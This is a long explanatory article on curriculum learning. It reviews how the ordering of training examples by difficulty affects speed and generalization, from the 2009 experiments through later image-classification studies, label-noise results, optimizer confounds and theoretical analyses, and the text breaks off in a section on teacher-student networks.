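# Curriculum learning: how the order and difficulty of training examples affect generalization

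## What a curriculum is and what it is compared with

Curriculum learning is a way of training a machine-learning model on examples arranged by difficulty, usually from easy to hard, instead of in random order. The analogy is with school, where pupils learn arithmetic years before calculus. The idea goes back at least to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on "starting small", and Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) formally defined it in *Curriculum Learning*. Researchers have since tried it on image recognition, translation, speech, robotics and language models, with uneven results. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, answered "yes, but not always" to the question of whether it helps. Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021) were more enthusiastic in their own survey, also titled *Curriculum Learning*, but conceded that it had not become mainstream practice.

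### Ordinary training, without a curriculum

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates which way each weight should move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a little in that direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. This procedure is called gradient descent. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

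Standard training draws every batch uniformly at random from the whole training set. This is called random order, and it is the baseline for nearly every comparison that follows. Its advantage is that each batch is a fair sample, so on average the weights move in a direction that reduces the loss on the full data set. A curriculum deliberately gives up this advantage, at least for a while.

The goal of training is generalization, meaning right answers on examples that were not in the training set. Researchers measure it with a held-back test set, since a large network can reach low loss on the training examples by memorizing them.

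Training order can also do harm. A network that trains on one task and then on another often loses much of its skill at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting also happens within a single task, when a network misclassifies some examples it had earlier classified correctly, and these may be disproportionately the hard ones. So it matters whether a curriculum keeps using easy examples after it introduces hard ones.

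Language models also go through a different kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times without being given a worked solution. An automatic checker rewards the attempts that pass, and the update makes similar answers more likely. As Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) explain in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, the reward usually follows a simple rule, such as one point for a correct final answer to a math problem and zero otherwise. The success rate, p, is the share of attempts that succeed.

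### The three parts of a curriculum

Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, split a curriculum into two functions. The scoring function gives each example a number for its difficulty, and the pacing function fixes how much of the sorted data is available at each training step. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, list the order as a third part, because the same scores and the same pace can run forwards, backwards or shuffled. With N examples and T training steps, the procedure goes like this:

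1. Before training starts, compute a score s(x) for every example x.
2. Sort the examples by score: lowest first for a curriculum, highest first for an anti-curriculum, shuffled for a random curriculum.
3. At step t, compute the pool size g(t) and take the first g(t) examples on the list.
4. Draw a batch uniformly at random from that pool and update the weights as usual.
5. Repeat from step 3 until step T.

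Once g(t) reaches N, the rest of the run is ordinary training in random order. Both teams also kept the classes balanced within the pool, since otherwise the "easy" images might come mostly from one class, such as ships.

Wu and colleagues describe the pace using b, the fraction of the data available at the start, and a, the fraction of the run that passes before all the data is available. For a linear pace, this gives g(t) = N × min(1, b + (1 − b) × t/(aT)). Other shapes (step, exponential, logarithmic and so on) connect the same two end points differently. Setting b = 1 gives ordinary training. When a is above 1, as in some of their runs, training stops before the hardest examples are added.

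Suppose a dataset has ten examples, A to J, with difficulty scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. Training lasts 100 steps, and the pool starts at 20% of the data and reaches the full set at step 80. The formula becomes g(t) = 2 + t/10, rounded down, so one example joins the pool every ten steps. For the random curriculum, the shuffled order is F, B, I, D, A, J, G, C, H, E.

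| Step | Pool size | Curriculum | Anti-curriculum | Random curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | A B | J I | F B |
| 20 | 4 | A B C D | J I H G | F B I D |
| 40 | 6 | A B C D E F | J I H G F E | F B I D A J |
| 60 | 8 | A B C D E F G H | J I H G F E D C | F B I D A J G C |
| 80 to 100 | 10 | all | all | all |

The schedule changes how often each example comes up as well as when. If each step draws a single example, random order gives all ten examples about 10 draws each over the run. Under the curriculum, A gets about 20 draws and J gets 2. This kind of curriculum is therefore partly a reweighting of the data towards easy examples, and a gain over random order could come from the reweighting, from the sequence, or just from starting on a small pool.

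The controls help to separate these effects. A random curriculum has the same growing pool and the same uneven exposure, but it orders examples without regard to difficulty. If it does as well as the curriculum, the difficulty scores contributed nothing. An anti-curriculum uses the same scores but starts with the hardest examples. Hacohen and Weinshall point out that a small early pool acts like a higher learning rate, so a fair comparison has to tune the learning rate separately for each condition. They note that an influential 2018 experiment by Weinshall and colleagues did not do this. When they reran it with tuning, the curriculum still helped.

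The 2009 definition is more abstract. Let P(z) be the target distribution over examples z, and let W(z), between 0 and 1, be the weight of example z at some stage of training. The model trains on a distribution Q(z) proportional to W(z)P(z). A sequence of such distributions is a curriculum if their entropy (roughly, their diversity) rises from stage to stage, no example's weight ever falls, and every weight ends at 1. The ten-example case fits, since the entropy of a uniform pool of n examples is log n and the pool grows from 2 to 10. The anti-curriculum and the random curriculum also fit, because none of the conditions involves difficulty. Bengio and colleagues say that they had left "easy" undefined at that point.

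Later work loosened the definition. Wang and colleagues describe schedules that drop the easy subset when they move on to the next. They also describe broader definitions under which any weighting of the data that changes during training is a curriculum, including methods that favour the hardest examples. The score-and-pace procedure is narrower because it fixes the scores before training, which excludes methods in which difficulty depends on the model's current state.

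### What counts as difficult

Most of the judgement in designing a curriculum goes into choosing the scoring function. Some scores come from people, such as school grade levels, expert ratings, or the share of contestants who solved a competition problem. Others measure a feature of the example, such as its length, the number of symbols, or the number of reasoning steps in a solution. A score can also be a reference model's loss or confidence on the example. For problems with checkable answers, one can sample K attempts from the model about to be trained and use its success rate p, where a low p means a hard problem.

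These choices seem to matter little for images. Wu and colleagues compared several model-based scores on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found high rank correlations between them. (A rank correlation is 1 when two scores order the examples identically and 0 when the orderings are unrelated.) The loss of a ResNet-18 network after 10 epochs correlated at 0.84 with a published score based on how consistently networks classify an image left out of their training set. The exception was the same network's loss after 200 epochs, which correlated at only 0.07 to 0.10 with the other scores. By then the network had probably memorized the training set, so nearly every image had a loss close to zero and the ranking was noise. The general agreement is not very surprising, because all of these scores came from convolutional networks trained on the same images.

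On reasoning problems, human-style difficulty scores don't consistently match how difficult the problems are for language models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the recorded answers of thousands of language models using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty β with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), and the method finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models solved which problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with this fitted difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Answer length correlated with it at 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. *RIDE* (2025), which used 35 models and 2,000 math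 questions, found a correlation of 0.34 between human-rated and model-derived difficulty.

These measures probably disagree so much because each also reflects things other than difficulty. Length is easy to compute, but *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) argues that it mostly tracks verbosity, so a long-winded easy problem gets a high score. The paper also argues that loss depends on the checkpoint and reflects both the model's limitations and the task's difficulty. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) adds that many hard problems have short, generic statements, so the loss on the statement is a poor guide to difficulty, while the loss over a full solution is mostly noise from wording and style. It proposes using the loss on roughly the first 100 tokens of the response, taken from a deliberately perturbed model. That loss correlated better with difficulty, but another language model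 supplied the difficulty labels, so I don't think the question is settled.

A difficulty score based on model performance can also become outdated as a model trains. Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes, simple predictors that use a network's internal activations, to recover difficulty labels. Their best probes reached a rank correlation of 0.88 for labels based on human contestants and 0.58 for labels based on language model results. During RLVR training of a small math model, the probe for the human labels improved and the probe for the model-derived labels got worse. However, the two sets of labels cover different problems (competition mathematics and school word problems), which may explain part of the gap.

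The choice of difficulty score can reverse which order works better. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on 20,000 math problems and changed only their order. On GSM8K, random order gave 62.5% accuracy. When the problems were sorted by number of reasoning steps, easy-first order gave 60.4% and hard-first 70.9%. When they were sorted by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, easy-first gave 65.4% and hard-first 60.2%. Each test used 512 problems, so gaps of two or three points mean little, but the ten-point gap between the two step-based orders is harder to dismiss. Even scores that broadly agree can give different results. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) reports that problems with more reasoning steps had lower success rates across three models, yet a curriculum built on success rate did markedly worse than one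 built on step counts.

### The experiments of 2009

Bengio and colleagues avoided most of this trouble by choosing tasks where "easy" was fairly obvious. In the first task, a network with three hidden layers sorted 32×32 grey images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy training set held only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and the target set held the full variety. The network trained on the easy set up to a "switch epoch", then on the target set until epoch 256 or until the error on held-out validation images stopped improving. They tried switch epochs of 0 (no curriculum) and the powers of two from 2 to 128, with 20 random initializations each. The latest switch, at epoch 128, gave the lowest test error. They published the errors only as a plot, so the exact gain is not available.

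The curriculum network had seen more distinct images than the baseline, which alone could explain the result. To check, they trained a network on both sets mixed together. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum, and about as well as a curriculum that switched sets at epoch 16. They had also tuned the learning rate and network size for the baseline, which if anything favoured it. However, the mixed network never got a final stretch on the target images alone, and they did not test a random curriculum. The experiment therefore does not show how much the easiness of the first set mattered.

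The second experiment trained a small language model on 631 million five-word windows from Wikipedia. The model learned to score the true last word of a window above a randomly chosen substitute. The curriculum expanded the vocabulary in stages. The first pass used only the windows made up entirely of the 5,000 most frequent words, about 270 million windows, and each later pass added another 5,000 words, up to 20,000. The baseline used all 20,000 words from the start. On 10,000 unseen windows, the average logarithm of the true word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without. The difference was statistically significant but small. If the logarithm is natural, the true word typically ranked about 16th with the curriculum and 17th without.

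### Three different claims

People who say that a curriculum "works" may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model learns faster, that it ends at a better solution, or that it can handle harder problems than any it trained on.

Speed is measured by the number of training steps a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose that random order reaches 80% after 10,000 steps and a curriculum after 5,000, and that both level off at 85%. The curriculum is faster, but its final accuracy is no better. If both runs stopped at step 5,000, the curriculum would also appear more accurate, so a comparison of final accuracy needs runs long enough to level off. Surveys tend to report faster training and better final performance together, though they are separate findings. For example, Wang and colleagues cite a translation system that cut training time by up to 70%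 and gained up to 2.2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

The 2009 experiments are mainly evidence about final performance rather than training speed. In the language model experiment, the curriculum was behind for the first billion or so updates, as expected given that the test included words the model had not yet seen. It pulled ahead shortly after the vocabulary reached full size, and the gap was still widening later in training. In the shape experiment, the best network trained on easy images for 128 epochs before starting on the target set, so its curriculum was not fast either. Bengio and colleagues proposed both faster convergence and better minima of the loss as hypotheses. Jia and colleagues suggest that which effect appears depends on the choice of score. In their runs, scores based on the model's internal state mostly affected the speed and stability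 of training, while scores tied to the task affected final performance.

Neither 2009 experiment tested the claim about harder problems, because both used test data of the kind that training had ended with, the full range of shapes and the full vocabulary. Testing that claim requires out-of-distribution difficulty, meaning problems harder than any in training. Kordi and colleagues came closer, though without a curriculum. They split each data set into ten difficulty bins, fine-tuned a model on one bin and tested it on the rest. The gains shrank as the difficulty gap between the training and test bins grew, and across wide gaps the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning.

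## Easy-to-hard order against random order in image classification

By 2020, published results on curricula conflicted. Bengio and colleagues and, ten years later, Hacohen and Weinshall found that training on easy examples first beat random order, but some translation researchers reported that training on the hardest first did as well or better. The experiments were also hard to compare. *CurBench*, a later attempt at a common benchmark, cites two methods that were both tested on ImageNet but with different networks.

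Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 networks on four sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes), FOOD101 (75,000 training photographs of dishes) and FOOD101N (310,000 training photographs with unreliable labels). Easy-first order gave no significant gain in ordinary training, but it helped when training was very short or when many labels were wrong.

### Networks have an order of their own

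"When Do Curricula Work?" (Wu et al., 2021) first tests whether networks learn images in a consistent order when none is imposed. For every CIFAR-10 image, it records the learned epoch, which is the first epoch from which the network classifies the image correctly for the rest of training. If a network gets an image right at epochs 3 and 4, wrong at 5, and right from 6 to the end, the learned epoch is 6.

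The order in which networks spontaneously learn examples is called the implicit curriculum. Across 142 combinations of architecture and optimization settings, this order was broadly similar within each family of networks. It was much more similar among convolutional networks, the usual type for images, than between them and fully connected networks, which have no built-in treatment of neighbouring pixels. Without such similarity, a difficulty score taken from one network would be of little use for training another.

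The consistency score, or c-score, is the probability that a network classifies an image correctly after training on a random subset of the data that leaves the image out. An image that is classified correctly even when the subsets are small probably resembles many others in its class, and it counts as easy. The published c-scores for CIFAR-10 required training 18,000 networks, according to *Does the Definition of Difficulty Matter?* (Rampp, Milling and colleagues, 2024). Wu and colleagues also used a version that needs much less computation, in which they split the training set into four parts, trained on three, and recorded the loss on the fourth.

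The next experiment tested whether an imposed order changes the learning sequence. The network trained on 20% of the images for the first 80% of the run, then on all of them. Easy-first order left the sequence close to the usual one, while hardest-first order led the network to learn difficult images sooner. A network trained on random batches already learns the easy images first, which may partly explain why curricula add so little in ordinary training.

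### Luck and the choice of baseline

The main experiment combined six shapes of pacing function with five starting fractions b (from 0.25% to 80% of the data) and six values of a (from 1% to 160% of the run), for a total of 180 schedules. Each schedule ran in three orders (easy first, hardest first and random curriculum) with three random seeds, which required 1,620 runs per data set. All of these runs used a ResNet-50 network and the c-score. A full-length run lasted 35,200 steps, or 100 epochs. Another 540 runs used plain random order.

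Wu and colleagues calculated three baselines from those 540 runs. The simplest is the average of all the runs. For a stricter baseline that imitates the search over schedules, they divided the runs into 180 groups of three, averaged each group, and kept the best average. The third is the average of the three best individual runs.

Many schedules in all three orders beat the simple average, but none significantly beat the baselines that accounted for the search over schedules. The gains over the simple average are therefore mostly luck. Suppose that schedules have no effect, every condition has a true accuracy of 78%, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. An average of three runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, and the best of 180 such averages will typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above the true value. The best schedule would score nearly 78.5%,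 and a researcher who compared it with the simple average would report a spurious gain of almost half a point.

Example order made no visible difference either. The best average on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100 both came from a random curriculum. So if the schedules had any small benefit, it came from changing the size of the pool, not from showing easy images first. Full-length runs on FOOD101 gave the same null result.

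### Very short runs

At 17,600 steps (50 epochs), curricula were still no better than random order. Easy-first order was ahead at 1,760 steps (five epochs), and its lead was larger at 352 steps (one epoch). Hardest-first order did not help at either of these shorter lengths. Easy-first order also improved accuracy on FOOD101 at five epochs. Wu and colleagues plotted the accuracies but gave no exact figures for the gains.

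At 352 steps the random curriculum also beat random order consistently, so part of the gain has nothing to do with difficulty. In random order, the network trains on each of its 45,000 images about once in 352 batches of 128. If the pool stays at 10% of the data, the network trains on 4,500 images about ten times each. Many of the best schedules at this length started with a small pool and kept it small for much of the run. With so few steps, repeating a small set of images may work better than training on every image once. Easy-first order still did better than the random curriculum in these short runs, which suggests that the difficulty scores also helped.

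A toy experiment shows how quickly the effects of order can fade. The master's thesis *Deep Learning Training Procedure Augmentations* (Simionescu, 2020) describes a test by a colleague, Cosmin Pascaru, on 48 images of handwritten zeros and ones. Pascaru split the images into six batches and trained a small network on all 720 possible orders of the batches. After one epoch, test accuracy ranged from 67.1% to 90.3% depending on the order. After 13 epochs it ranged from 98.4% to 99.5%, though from the second epoch onwards he continued from only 12 selected runs each time.

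Results from a more realistic task also offer some support. In *Image-Caption Difficulty for Efficient Weakly-Supervised Object Detection from In-the-Wild Data*, Nebbia and Kovashka (2024) scored images partly by how well each one matched its caption, and those scores brought the largest gains when training time was limited.

### Wrong labels

Wu and colleagues tested label noise by shuffling the labels of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 training images and recomputing the difficulty scores on the noisy data. Easy-first order beat the other orders and the baseline by a large margin at every noise level. A wrong label usually conflicts with what the network has learned from similar images, so mislabelled images get a high loss and are ranked among the hardest.

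The best schedules at 20% and 60% noise in effect left out the noisy images for the whole run. With a step-shaped pace, b = 0.8 and a = 1.6, for example, training uses only the easiest 80% of the data because it ends before the rest becomes available. At 60% noise, b = 0.4 likewise limits training to the clean 40%. The matching value at 40% noise would be 0.6, which the search did not include.

A schedule in which the model never moves on to the hard examples is closer to data cleaning than to a school curriculum. It is still useful if a data set has many bad labels and nobody knows which ones they are. Easy-first order also performed better on FOOD101N, where the label errors are natural rather than artificial, but that comparison used one random seed and only 72 schedules.

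### Baselines with less tuning than the method

Correcting for the search accounts for luck, but the baseline may also be poorly tuned. Wu and colleagues used the same optimizer settings in every condition, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 even in the shortest runs. Hacohen and Weinshall warn that a small early pool acts like a higher learning rate, so some of the gain at 352 steps could come from making up for a learning rate that was too low for such a short run.

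*Curriculum Learning with Adam* (Weber, Jumelet and colleagues, 2023) tests an automated curriculum called commentaries, in which a teacher network gives each training example a weight between 0 and 1 that changes as the student network trains. Weber and colleagues reproduced the published speed gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the gains appeared only with poorly chosen settings, such as a low learning rate. After proper tuning, training without the teacher was as good or better, even though the teacher's policy looked sensible, with selective weights early on and more even ones later.

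Replacing the individual weights in each batch with the batch average stopped the teacher from favouring one example over another, but did not reduce the speed gain. Simple schedules that raised every example's weight over time, regardless of the data, sometimes produced a similar gain.

The way Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, sets its step sizes explains this result. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, taken over a much longer period, and moves each parameter by an amount proportional to m/√v. When gradients grow steadily, v lags behind m because it still includes the smaller gradients from earlier steps, so the updates are larger than the nominal learning rate implies. If the gradient grows in proportion to the step number t, m is close to the current gradient g, while v over the first few hundred steps is close to the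 average of all the squares so far, which is g²/3. The update is then about √3, or 1.7, times its normal size. A curriculum that gives examples more weight over time therefore effectively increases the learning rate.

Wu and colleagues used a different optimizer for their curriculum runs, so this fault does not apply to them. More generally, though, the review *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that tests of curricula rarely separate the effect of the sampling from that of the optimizer's internal state.

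### Whether the scoring function matters

Wu and colleagues relied on the c-score because it correlated highly with the other difficulty scores they tried. Rampp and colleagues examined difficulty scores more closely, on CIFAR-10 and on DCASE2020, a set of ten-second audio recordings that the network classifies by type of location.

Difficulty rankings differ when the same network is retrained with a new random seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the batches. On CIFAR-10, rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.51 when based on final loss and 0.59 when based on the epoch in which each example was learned. With different architectures, the figures were 0.43 and 0.42. Averaging over several seeds made the rankings more stable. Averaged rankings from different scoring functions had a correlation of 0.72, higher than most single functions had across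 seeds. A difficulty ranking from one training run is therefore partly noise, and averaging several runs probably matters more than the definition of difficulty.

High agreement across seeds can also be misleading. Prediction depth, the number of layers the network needs before its answer settles, had the highest agreement, at 0.79. But it takes only 20 values, and 21,135 of the 50,000 images had the same one. Rampp and colleagues left tied images in the data set's original order, so rankings with many ties agree partly because they share that order.

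They then trained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, in 264 curriculum runs on CIFAR-10 and 216 on the recordings. The table's result for each "best" schedule is an average over three seeds.

| Condition | CIFAR-10 | DCASE2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Best easy-first schedule | 84.4% | 57.7% |
| Best single run in random order | 83.9% | 58.3% |
| Average of the best three runs in random order | 83.9% | 57.6% |
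| Average of all 15 runs in random order | 83.4% | 55.5% |
| Best random curriculum | 82.9% | 55.8% |
| Best hardest-first schedule | 82.9% | 56.0% |

The 84.4% is the best result from 40 easy-first combinations of score and pace, while the 83.4% is an average for one fixed set-up. This is the same mismatch as before, and Rampp and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias. Compared with the best three random-order runs, the gain is half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on the recordings. The winning schedule on CIFAR-10 also used the c-score, which relies on 18,000 networks. For comparison, pretraining the same network on ImageNet gave 93.6%.

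Unlike Wu and colleagues, they found that order mattered. On average, easy-first schedules did better than random curricula, which did better than hardest-first schedules. The gaps were wider when the pool grew more slowly. But most of the schedules did worse than random order, and only easy-first order with the fastest pace did marginally better on both data sets. Order therefore mainly affected how much harm a slow schedule did. This is probably compatible with the earlier null result, which was based largely on the best schedules for each order.

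On CIFAR-10, more stable difficulty rankings were associated with higher accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.76 within each scoring function. On the recordings, the correlation was about zero. Networks trained in opposite orders also seemed to make partly different mistakes. When Rampp and colleagues averaged the predictions of two to four networks, ensembles that included curriculum-trained networks tended to beat those made up only of networks trained in random order.

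### Later tests and the limits of the evidence

Recent image experiments still do not support easy-first order in general. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) ordered whole image data sets instead of single images, and hard-to-easy order generally did better over three runs. The selection problem recurred in a 2026 study of image segmentation by Torpey and colleagues. According to a review, *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), ordering images by the model's uncertainty did not consistently beat random order in that study, and its best result depended on choosing the starting image in hindsight.

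The strongest recent evidence that order matters comes from outside vision. In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 12 synthetic tasks with exact difficulty levels. Unlike a random curriculum, their control matches the curriculum's total exposure to each difficulty level and changes only the timing. If a curriculum draws 30% of its examples from one level over the whole run, the control draws 30% from that level at every step.

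With a medium budget, Shin and Alvarez-Melis's smooth easy-to-hard schedule reached 72.1% accuracy on the hardest level, against 66.1% for uniform sampling. Overall accuracy was nearly equal, at 79.7% and 79.2%. The exposure-matched control did not produce the gain on hard examples. The same schedule in reverse did worse on the hardest level in 92 of 99 comparisons. However, the easy-to-hard runs ended on mostly hard examples, so part of the advantage may come from seeing those examples last. In Wu and colleagues' schedules, the training pool usually grew to the full data set, with no extra weight on hard images at the end. Shin and Alvarez-Melis also found much weaker effects when they fine-tuned pretrained models on real data.

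Wu and colleagues used their computing budget to test many schedules rather than many tasks and model sizes, and they warned against extending their conclusions to tasks unlike the ones they studied. Their results also do not cover methods that update difficulty as the model learns, or that pick examples from the middle of the difficulty range.

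## Why starting with easy examples could change the result

Training on the full data set is the most direct way to lower the loss on it, so it isn't obvious why starting with easy examples should help. Bengio and colleagues borrowed an explanation from numerical optimization. Later researchers proved narrower results about models simple enough to analyze, and most of those results are about training speed.

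### Following a minimum as the problem gets harder

A loss function can have several minima. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it usually ends in whichever valley it started in. A continuation method first smooths the function until only one minimum is left and finds that minimum. It then gradually removes the smoothing and follows the minimum as it moves. Chemists have used such methods to find stable arrangements of molecules.

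The function f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² + x has its lowest minimum, −5.44, at x = −1.47 and a higher one, −2.62, at x = 1.35. Gradient descent with small steps from x = 2 ends at the higher minimum. Smoothing replaces the function's value at each x with its average over normally distributed points with mean x and variance s. Apart from a constant, this gives x⁴ + (6s − 4)x² + x.

| Smoothing s | Smoothed function | Minimum followed |
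|---|---|---|
| 1 | x⁴ + 2x² + x | −0.24 |
| 2/3 | x⁴ + x | −0.63 |
| 1/3 | x⁴ − 2x² + x | −1.11 |
| 0 | x⁴ − 4x² + x | −1.47 |

With s = 1 there is only one minimum, so gradient descent from x = 2 reaches −0.24. A second minimum appears when s falls below 5/12. By then the solution has moved to x = −1, on the side of the better minimum, and it stays on that side.

The method can fail because heavy smoothing nearly erases a valley that is deep but very narrow. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find the best minimum.

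"Curriculum Learning" (2009) proposed that a curriculum works in a similar way to a continuation method, which minimizes a series of functions C_λ as λ rises from 0 to 1. C_0 is easy to optimize, and C_1 is the real objective. In a curriculum, C_λ is the average loss on the reweighted data at stage λ, and the entropy of the reweighted distribution rises from stage to stage, as in the paper's definition of a curriculum.

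They made this comparison only "at an abstract level", and it is loose in several ways. The definition of a curriculum doesn't require the early objectives to be smoother. A deep network's loss on squares and circles alone is still non-convex, so it can have several minima. A continuation method also reaches the minimum at each stage before moving on, whereas a curriculum usually moves on after a set number of steps. And the best weights for the easy examples may be far from good weights for the full data.

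The 2009 shape experiment is some evidence for the idea. Networks with and without a curriculum both trained on the target images until their validation error stopped improving, yet they reached different errors. Bengio and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had settled in different minima. That fits the continuation explanation, but also any other reason why the starting weights would matter.

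### When there is only one minimum

If the loss has a single minimum, and training continues on the full data until it reaches that minimum, the order of the earlier examples can't affect the final solution. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and must fit the numbers 1 and 3 by least squares, so the best value of w is 2. Training on the 1 alone moves w towards 1, but training on both numbers then moves it to 2, wherever it starts.

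A strictly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction, has at most one minimum, so a curriculum can only change how fast training gets there, or the result of a run that stops early. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so a curriculum could in principle lead training to a different minimum. In practice, the early stages may still have little effect on the final result, and the null results from full-length training runs on images are consistent with that.

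Bengio and colleagues also ran two small tests with convex or very simple models. In the first, a linear classifier trained only on examples that the best possible classifier gets right had an error of 16.3%, against 17.1% with ordinary data. The examples were not ordered, so the benefit came from removing noisy ones. In the second, a perceptron (a single-layer classifier) made 200 updates, one per example, and had a lower error when the first examples had most of their irrelevant inputs set to zero. Because the run stopped after 200 updates, this is evidence of faster learning rather than a better final solution.

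A theorem in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives two conditions under which a curriculum needs fewer iterations. First, the easy problem's optimum must be closer to the final optimum than the starting point is, by at least the error left when the easy stage stops. Second, the easy problem must have a smaller κ (usually the condition number), so that gradient descent solves it faster. These conditions look too weak, because the easy stage could still end almost as far from the final optimum as training began. A curriculum saves iterations only if it shortens the later stage by more steps than the easy stage takes.

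### Faster progress in linear regression

Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, proved a result about training speed for linear regression, where the loss is convex. They defined an example's difficulty as its loss under the best possible model rather than the model being trained.

The argument is easiest to follow with one weight. Let e be the distance between the current weight and the best one. An example has input x, and its label misses the best model's prediction by Ψ, upwards or downwards with equal probability, so its difficulty is Ψ². A gradient step with learning rate η changes e to (1 − 2ηx²)e ± 2ηxΨ. Averaged over the two signs, the squared distance e² falls by

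4ηx²(1 − ηx²)e² − 4η²x²Ψ².

With x = 1, η = 0.1 and e = 1, the squared distance falls by 0.36 − 0.04Ψ² on average. An example that the best model fits perfectly (Ψ = 0) reduces it from 1 to 0.64. An example with Ψ = 3 leaves it unchanged on average, and harder examples tend to increase it. Weinshall and colleagues proved the same relationship for any number of weights.

The proof relies on labels that err equally in both directions, so the easy examples have the same optimum as the full data. "Difficult" here means only noisy. The difficulty term does not contain e, so easy examples have the same advantage late in training as at the start, and the formula gives no reason to add the hard ones later.

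Weinshall and colleagues found a reason to put easy examples first when they compared gradients in a convolutional network. At the start of training, the gradient from batches of 100 easy images pointed much closer to the gradient from the whole training set than the gradient from batches of 100 hard images did. The gap had narrowed after 10 epochs and was insignificant after 20.

They also proved that, among equally difficult examples, those with a higher loss under the current model bring faster progress, given small steps and a condition on the data distribution. So the most useful example is one that the current model gets wrong and the best model would get right. This removes some of the apparent conflict between curricula and hard-example mining, which gives more training to examples the current model gets wrong, because the two methods measure difficulty against different models. The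 result fails if difficulty varies, because close to the optimum a high current loss mostly indicates a noisy label.

In the image experiments, a classifier built on a larger pretrained network scored the difficulty of the examples. Curricula always sped up early training. On five classes of small mammals, a network with 4,557 parameters reached higher final accuracy with a curriculum, while one with 1,208,101 parameters reached the same accuracy with or without it. The gain in final accuracy was also larger for sets of similar animals than for easily separated classes such as camels, clocks and buses.

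The theorem supports only the claim about speed, and Weinshall and colleagues said that it does not address final performance. The evidence for better final performance comes from the experiments, which lacked the learning-rate tuning that Hacohen and Weinshall added when they reran them.

### A steeper objective with the same optimum

Hacohen and Weinshall later analyzed how a curriculum changes the training objective. They gave each example a utility of e^(−L), where L is its loss, so utility falls from 1 toward 0 as the loss grows from zero. Ordinary training then corresponds to maximizing average utility, and a curriculum corresponds to maximizing a weighted average with more weight on easy examples.

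The weighted average equals the ordinary average plus the covariance between utility and weight, summed over the examples. The covariance is large when a model does best on the examples with the most weight. Suppose there are four examples and three possible settings of the weights, and the curriculum starts with the two easy examples.

| Setting | Utility on the easy pair | Utility on the hard pair | Average over all four | Average over the easy pair |
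|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.850 |
| B | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.950 |

The covariance term is the difference between the last two columns. Setting A is best on the full data. The curriculum makes the objective steeper in the sense that it widens A's lead over B from 0.10 to 0.30. But it also puts C ahead of A, because C does very well on easy examples and badly on hard ones.

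Hacohen and Weinshall rule out cases like C by assuming that the best setting also has the largest covariance with the curriculum's weights. The best setting then remains the best, and its lead over every other setting grows or stays the same. Their ideal curriculum weights each example in proportion to its utility under the best model. For this curriculum, the assumption holds if the variance of utility is roughly equal across all plausible settings. The example doesn't meet this condition, since C's utilities vary far more than A's.

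The ideal curriculum requires knowing the best model before training starts. The proof also concerns average utility, whereas networks normally minimize average loss, and it covers one fixed weighting rather than a sequence of stages. Even if the result carried over to real training, an objective with the same optimum could make a good solution easier to find but could not improve the best solution.

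In their experiments on 3,000 images of five kinds of small mammal, repeated 50 times, networks trained with the curriculum learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy than networks trained in random order. A curriculum with random difficulty rankings did about as well as random order, so the gain came from the difficulty scores. The benefit was smaller for a stronger network trained on all of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues later ran a larger search and found no benefit in full-length training runs.

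Hacohen and Weinshall also found that, on the small-mammal task, the average gradient over the easiest 10% of images was far from the average over all images, while a random 10% gave nearly the same gradient as the full set. They suggest that the curriculum steers training towards different local minima. That could explain why training ends at a better solution, but it is closer to the continuation idea than to their own theorem, in which the optimum does not move.

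### Learning which inputs to ignore

In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) studied a case where they could calculate the final accuracy. A fixed single-layer "teacher" network labels each example, and a single-layer "student" network learns from the labels. The teacher uses only some of the inputs, and the student doesn't know which ones. The irrelevant inputs are all zero in easy examples and vary randomly in hard ones.

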